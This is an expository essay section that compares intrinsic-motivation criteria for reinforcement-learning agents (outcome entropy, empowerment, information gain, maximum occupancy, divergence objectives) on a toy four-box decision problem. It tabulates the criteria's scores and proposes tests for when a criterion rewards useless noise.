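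In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Adriana Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose by trial and error between seeking surprise and avoiding it. It favors whichever changes the entropy of its experience more, up or down, relative to acting at random. Suppose acting at random in a quiet maze produces 4 bits of entropy, seeking surprise produces 6, and avoiding surprise produces 3. Then the agent will seek surprise. If rocks keep falling and the figures are 7, 7.5 and 3, it will avoid surprise.

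A television that stays on regardless of what the agent does has little effect on this comparison. But if the agent has a remote control, it can keep pressing the button and raise the entropy of its experience far above what random action produces. The agent controls whether the screen changes but not which picture comes next, and both count as success in the comparison.

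## What the criteria recommend in one shared decision problem

A television with a remote control offers an agent noise and a little control at the same time. The criteria are easier to compare when reward, noise, control and learning come in separate boxes. Suppose an agent can open one of four boxes and press a button inside it:

- The paying box has one button, which always pays 1.
- The noise box has one button, which lights one of eight lamps at random.
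- The control box has four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp.
- The coin box has one button, which drops a coin that always lands the same way up. The agent thinks heads and tails equally likely.

Only the paying box pays anything. The table gives the reward in units of utility and everything else in bits.

| Box | Expected reward | Outcome entropy of one press | Empowerment | Information gain on the first press | Maximum policy entropy inside the box |
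|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward opens the paying box. An agent that maximizes outcome entropy opens the noise box, one that maximizes empowerment or policy entropy opens the control box, and one that maximizes information gain opens the coin box. The control box has no outcome entropy because each button has only one possible result. Its lamps become unpredictable only if the agent picks a button at random.

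After one press, the coin box's outcome entropy and information gain both drop to zero, because an agent that has seen the coin land heads knows that it always will. The other boxes' scores never change. Even the first press of the coin button has no value to an agent that wants only reward, because no payment depends on the coin.

An agent could also maximize the entropy of the overall result, including its own choice of box and button. There are 15 possible results: a payment, twelve lamps and two sides of a coin. Entropy is highest, at log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits, when all 15 are equally likely. To achieve this, the agent opens the noise box 8 times in 15 and takes the payment once in 15. About 2.17 bits then come from its own choices, 0.13 from what it learns about the coin and 1.60 from noise.

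### What a bit costs

Most proposals add entropy to reward instead of replacing reward with entropy. If each bit of outcome entropy is worth c units of reward, the noise box is worth 3c, so it beats the paying box when c is above one third. An agent that values each bit of policy entropy or empowerment at c chooses the control box over the paying box when c is above one half. An agent that values each bit of information at c chooses the coin over the paying box when c is above 1.

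Lowering c doesn't ensure that the agent takes the payment, because random lamps can be added without penalty. Doubling the number of lamps adds one bit of entropy, so 16 lamps beat the payment when c is above one quarter, and 1,024 lamps beat it when c is above one tenth. At c = 0.01, a screen of static with 101 black or white pixels beats the payment. Raising the payment to 1,000 raises the number of pixels needed to just over 100,000. An old television picture of 640 by 480 pixels has about three times as many. An entropy bonus can already lead an agent to choose a dominated lottery, and here the amount it will give up grows with the size of the screen.

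The criteria also differ in how long the agent forgoes payments. Suppose it has 1,000 presses, can switch boxes at any time, and values a bit at 1.5 units. If it values bits of information gain, it presses the coin button once and then collects 999 payments. If it values bits of outcome entropy, it stays with the noise box, and if it values bits of policy entropy or empowerment, it stays with the control box. In both cases it collects nothing. The information seeker does well partly because there is only one coin, and with 1,000 coin boxes it would collect nothing either.

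The maximum occupancy principle is based on a weighted sum of two kinds of entropy and doesn't include payments. With α = 1, one step in the control box scores 2 bits and one step in the noise box scores 3β, so the noise box ranks higher when β is above two thirds. If the agent stays in one box, looking further ahead doesn't change this threshold, because the discount applies equally to both. Adding lamps lowers the threshold, to one third with 64 lamps. With β = 0, the setting in most of the published experiments, the control box always ranks higher.

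Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's version of the principle for partly hidden worlds counts the agent's beliefs as part of its state, so a change of belief adds to the entropy that β rewards. This doesn't raise the value of the coin box's first press, which is worth β because the side of the coin also determines the new belief. Each press in the noise box is worth 3β.

### An alarm and a display

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a similar choice, involving a machine whose alarm may sound once, at a time the agent can't predict, or never. At startup, the agent must permanently choose either to inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever sound but turns off a display, or to keep the display, which shows a digit the agent controls and a random color. The agent can hear the alarm in both cases.

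Inspecting is strictly better for gathering evidence. The agent already knows how the display works, so after inspecting it can still generate a realistic record of digits and colors. An agent that kept the display can't reconstruct the answer that inspecting would have given, because an alarm that hasn't sounded yet may sound later or never.

Viteri and colleagues calculated the best policy for each reward instead of training agents, so bad learning can't explain the results. Agents that maximize surprise or empowerment always keep the display. So do agents with a bonus for rarely seen observations, if they plan at least 64 steps ahead. The surprise maximizer keeps it because the colors are random, and the empowerment maximizer keeps it because it can control the digit. The researchers tested the maximum occupancy principle in a separate example with five states and equal weights on actions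 and outcomes. Under its best policies, the agent looked at the informative state only one time in three.

An agent that maximizes discounted information gain inspects the machine. Without discounting, it has no preference between inspecting and just listening. It starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm, and listening forever would also gain it those 2 bits on average. Viteri and colleagues prove that this tie can't arise when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some probability. In that case, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always has a higher total information gain. The coin box meets this condition because the coin can land in only two ways.

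### Theories that put the criteria into one formula

Several researchers have argued that these criteria are versions of one principle. The four boxes help check this claim, because if two criteria result in choosing different boxes, the principle alone can't determine the choice.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) compare two objectives for an agent whose preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes. An evidence objective maximizes the average log preference, which is ordinary expected utility. A divergence objective matches predicted outcomes to preferred ones by minimizing the relative entropy between their distributions. The two differ by exactly the outcome entropy, which the divergence objective rewards. By the fixed-action identity, this reward includes a reward for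 information gain, which Millidge and colleagues take to be the origin of information-seeking exploration.

A divergence objective rewards noise as much as information. Suppose the agent's preferred distribution makes the payment r times as probable as each of the other 14 results. An expected-utility maximizer takes the payment if r is above 1. An agent with a divergence objective takes it only if r is above 8, and otherwise opens the noise box. An agent that minimizes expected free energy takes it if r is above 2, and otherwise opens the coin box.

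The last result assumes that the noise box contains nothing for the agent to find out. If the designer's model treats the lit lamp as a hidden state that the agent discovers by looking, each press provides 3 bits of "information", and the noise box scores higher than the coin. Maximizing information gain keeps an agent from favoring noise only if the agent's action doesn't change the unknown facts.

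Millidge and colleagues also use divergence objectives to explain probability matching. If one option succeeds 90 percent of the time and another succeeds 10 percent of the time, people often choose the worse option about one time in ten. This lowers their success rate to 82 percent, from the 90 percent they would get by always choosing the better option. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration may make up for this loss in a changing world. That seems reasonable when the worse option might improve, but it gives no reason to keep choosing that option when the odds are known and fixed.

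*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) extends the divergence to include variables that the agent chooses or doesn't observe directly. Adding the parameters of the agent's world model introduces information gain, and adding its actions introduces empowerment or policy entropy, depending on the target distribution. The designer's choice of variables therefore strongly affects which box the agent chooses.

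When actions are the added variable, their full formula contains the mutual information between actions and outcomes plus a term that brings outcomes closer to the preferred distribution. If the agent has no preferences among outcomes, this second term rewards the entropy that remains once the action is known. The control box then scores 2 bits on the first term and 0 on the second, while the noise box scores 0 and 3. The sum is again total outcome entropy, so an agent that follows the full formula opens the noise box, although it would open the control box if it used only the empowerment term.

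Kiefer argues in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all maximize entropy under constraints. Empowerment requires that the agent's actions determine the outcomes. Active inference requires that outcomes fit the agent's preferences. Maximum occupancy has no explicit constraint, but Kiefer finds an implicit one in the way its models separate the agent from the world and treat death as a state without choices. This is a fair description of the family, but maximizing entropy, which the theories share, leads to the noise box on its own. The choice of any other box comes from the constraints.

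Some of the links between the theories are also looser than they look. Kiefer notes that a negative β turns maximum occupancy into an approximation of empowerment. With α = 1 and β = −1, the agent maximizes policy entropy minus the outcome entropy that remains once it has acted. Kiefer's derivation linking empowerment to free energy uses the same difference and equates it with mutual information. But mutual information starts from the entropy of the outcome, not of the policy:

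I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A), which is not in general H(A) − H(O|A)

For the noise box, the correct formula for empowerment gives 3 − 3 = 0 bits and the approximation gives 0 − 3 = −3 bits. Both give 2 bits for the control box, so both favor it. They no longer agree if all four buttons in the control box light the same lamp, because empowerment is then zero but the approximation still gives 2 bits.

Stas Tiomkin and colleagues make a more limited connection in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. They define generalized empowerment as the largest mutual information between a sequence of actions and a later sequence of states. This is ordinary empowerment when the agent acts throughout and only the final state counts. When the agent acts only once and the whole path afterward counts, the measure is what they call a "kicked" version of causal entropic forces. A third version measures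 how much a single action affects the distant future.

They tested all three versions on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Each version looked only half a second ahead, yet swung the pendulum back and forth until it reached the top after 10 to 13 seconds, then held it there with very little force. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a double pendulum whose only motor was at the joint between its two links.

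The kicked version leaves out all variety that the agent doesn't control, so this doesn't defend the original causal entropic force. In the original version, random kicks stand in for button presses, so the control box has 2 bits of path entropy and the noise box has 3. The noise box has none in the kicked version. The calculations also rely on the earlier shortcut for small pushes and assume small noise.

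The result also depends on the agent's sensors. In the model, random forces act on the pendulum the same way the motor does, so noise has a large effect wherever a push does. Tiomkin and colleagues say they must include an error in the agent's final reading to compare different states. Suppose a push and a random force both have a variance of 1, and the effects of both double near the top and halve near the bottom. If the reading also has an error of variance 1, the measure for a single push is 0.42 bits near the top and 0.13 bits near the bottom. With a perfect reading, it is 0.5 bits in both places, which gives the agent no reason to raise the pendulum.

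In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separate the agent's beliefs about what its actions will do from the function that scores those beliefs, so that researchers can swap one scoring function for another. Agents with identical beliefs can then open different boxes because their scoring functions differ.

### Four tests for a new criterion

Small changes to the boxes can show, without any training, what a criterion rewards. The table shows how each change affects the scores, in bits.

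| Change | Outcome entropy | Empowerment | Information gain | Maximum policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a panel with eight random patterns to the control box | 0 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Make every button in the control box light a random one of its four lamps | 0 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Press the coin button a second time | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Press the noise button a second time | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
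| Record which of two random shades each lamp in the control box has | 0 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Add a duplicate of every button in the control box | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 3 |

**Adding noise** that doesn't affect what the agent can earn, learn or control should leave the score unchanged. A criterion can fail by raising the score or by lowering it. Adding the flickering panel lowers the approximation to empowerment in Kiefer's derivation from 2 bits to −1, so an agent that used this approximation would avoid a harmless panel. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses two grid worlds to check for both kinds of failure. In one, the agent has to catch butterflies that move at random, and an agent rewarded for prediction errors chases their motion for its own sake. In the other, the agent has to find the exit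 of a motionless maze, and an agent that avoids surprise stays where it is. A good criterion should work in both worlds with the same settings.

Failing this test matters less where there is little useless noise. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 24 intrinsic rewards and measured how well the agents' learned world models supported later tasks. Curiosity rewards, a group that includes prediction error and disagreement among models, did best overall. Simple prediction error did well in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, while many rewards based on entropy or control brought no benefit there. The best reward varied with the task, so these tests can't replace trials in the setting where the agent will work.

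When the buttons stop determining which lamp lights, a measure of control should fall to zero. Outcome entropy rises instead, and policy entropy doesn't change. A program that estimates empowerment can fail this test even if empowerment as defined passes it. Belikov warns about a training shortcut that compares each outcome with outcomes from other situations, rather than with other possible outcomes in the same situation. If an agent spends half its time in the paying box and half pressing random buttons in the control box, payments make up half of all outcomes. The shortcut then assigns the paying box log₂ 2 = 1 bit of control, although it has only one button.

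A reward for learning should disappear once there is nothing left to learn. When the observation is repeated, the reward from outcome entropy disappears for the coin but not for the noise box. Control, such as having a steering wheel, stays just as useful with repeated use.

Rewards that measure how far an agent's beliefs move can also favor splitting one observation into several. Viteri and colleagues compare an option that reveals four unknown bits at once with one that reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. But one reward based on belief movement adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. This gives 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second, so an agent with this reward chooses the second option even though it learns less.

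Scores on some criteria can rise when the list of outcomes is made more detailed. Recording random shades of light adds a bit of outcome entropy, and duplicate buttons add a bit of policy entropy, although neither gives the agent anything new to learn or do. These changes don't affect empowerment or information gain, but other details can inflate them. If the record also shows which hand the agent used to press the button, empowerment in the control box rises from 2 bits to 3. If the coin has one of 1,024 equally likely serial numbers stamped on it, the first press provides 11 bits of information instead of 1. The expected reward is the same in every case because the payment depends on neither the hand nor the serial number.
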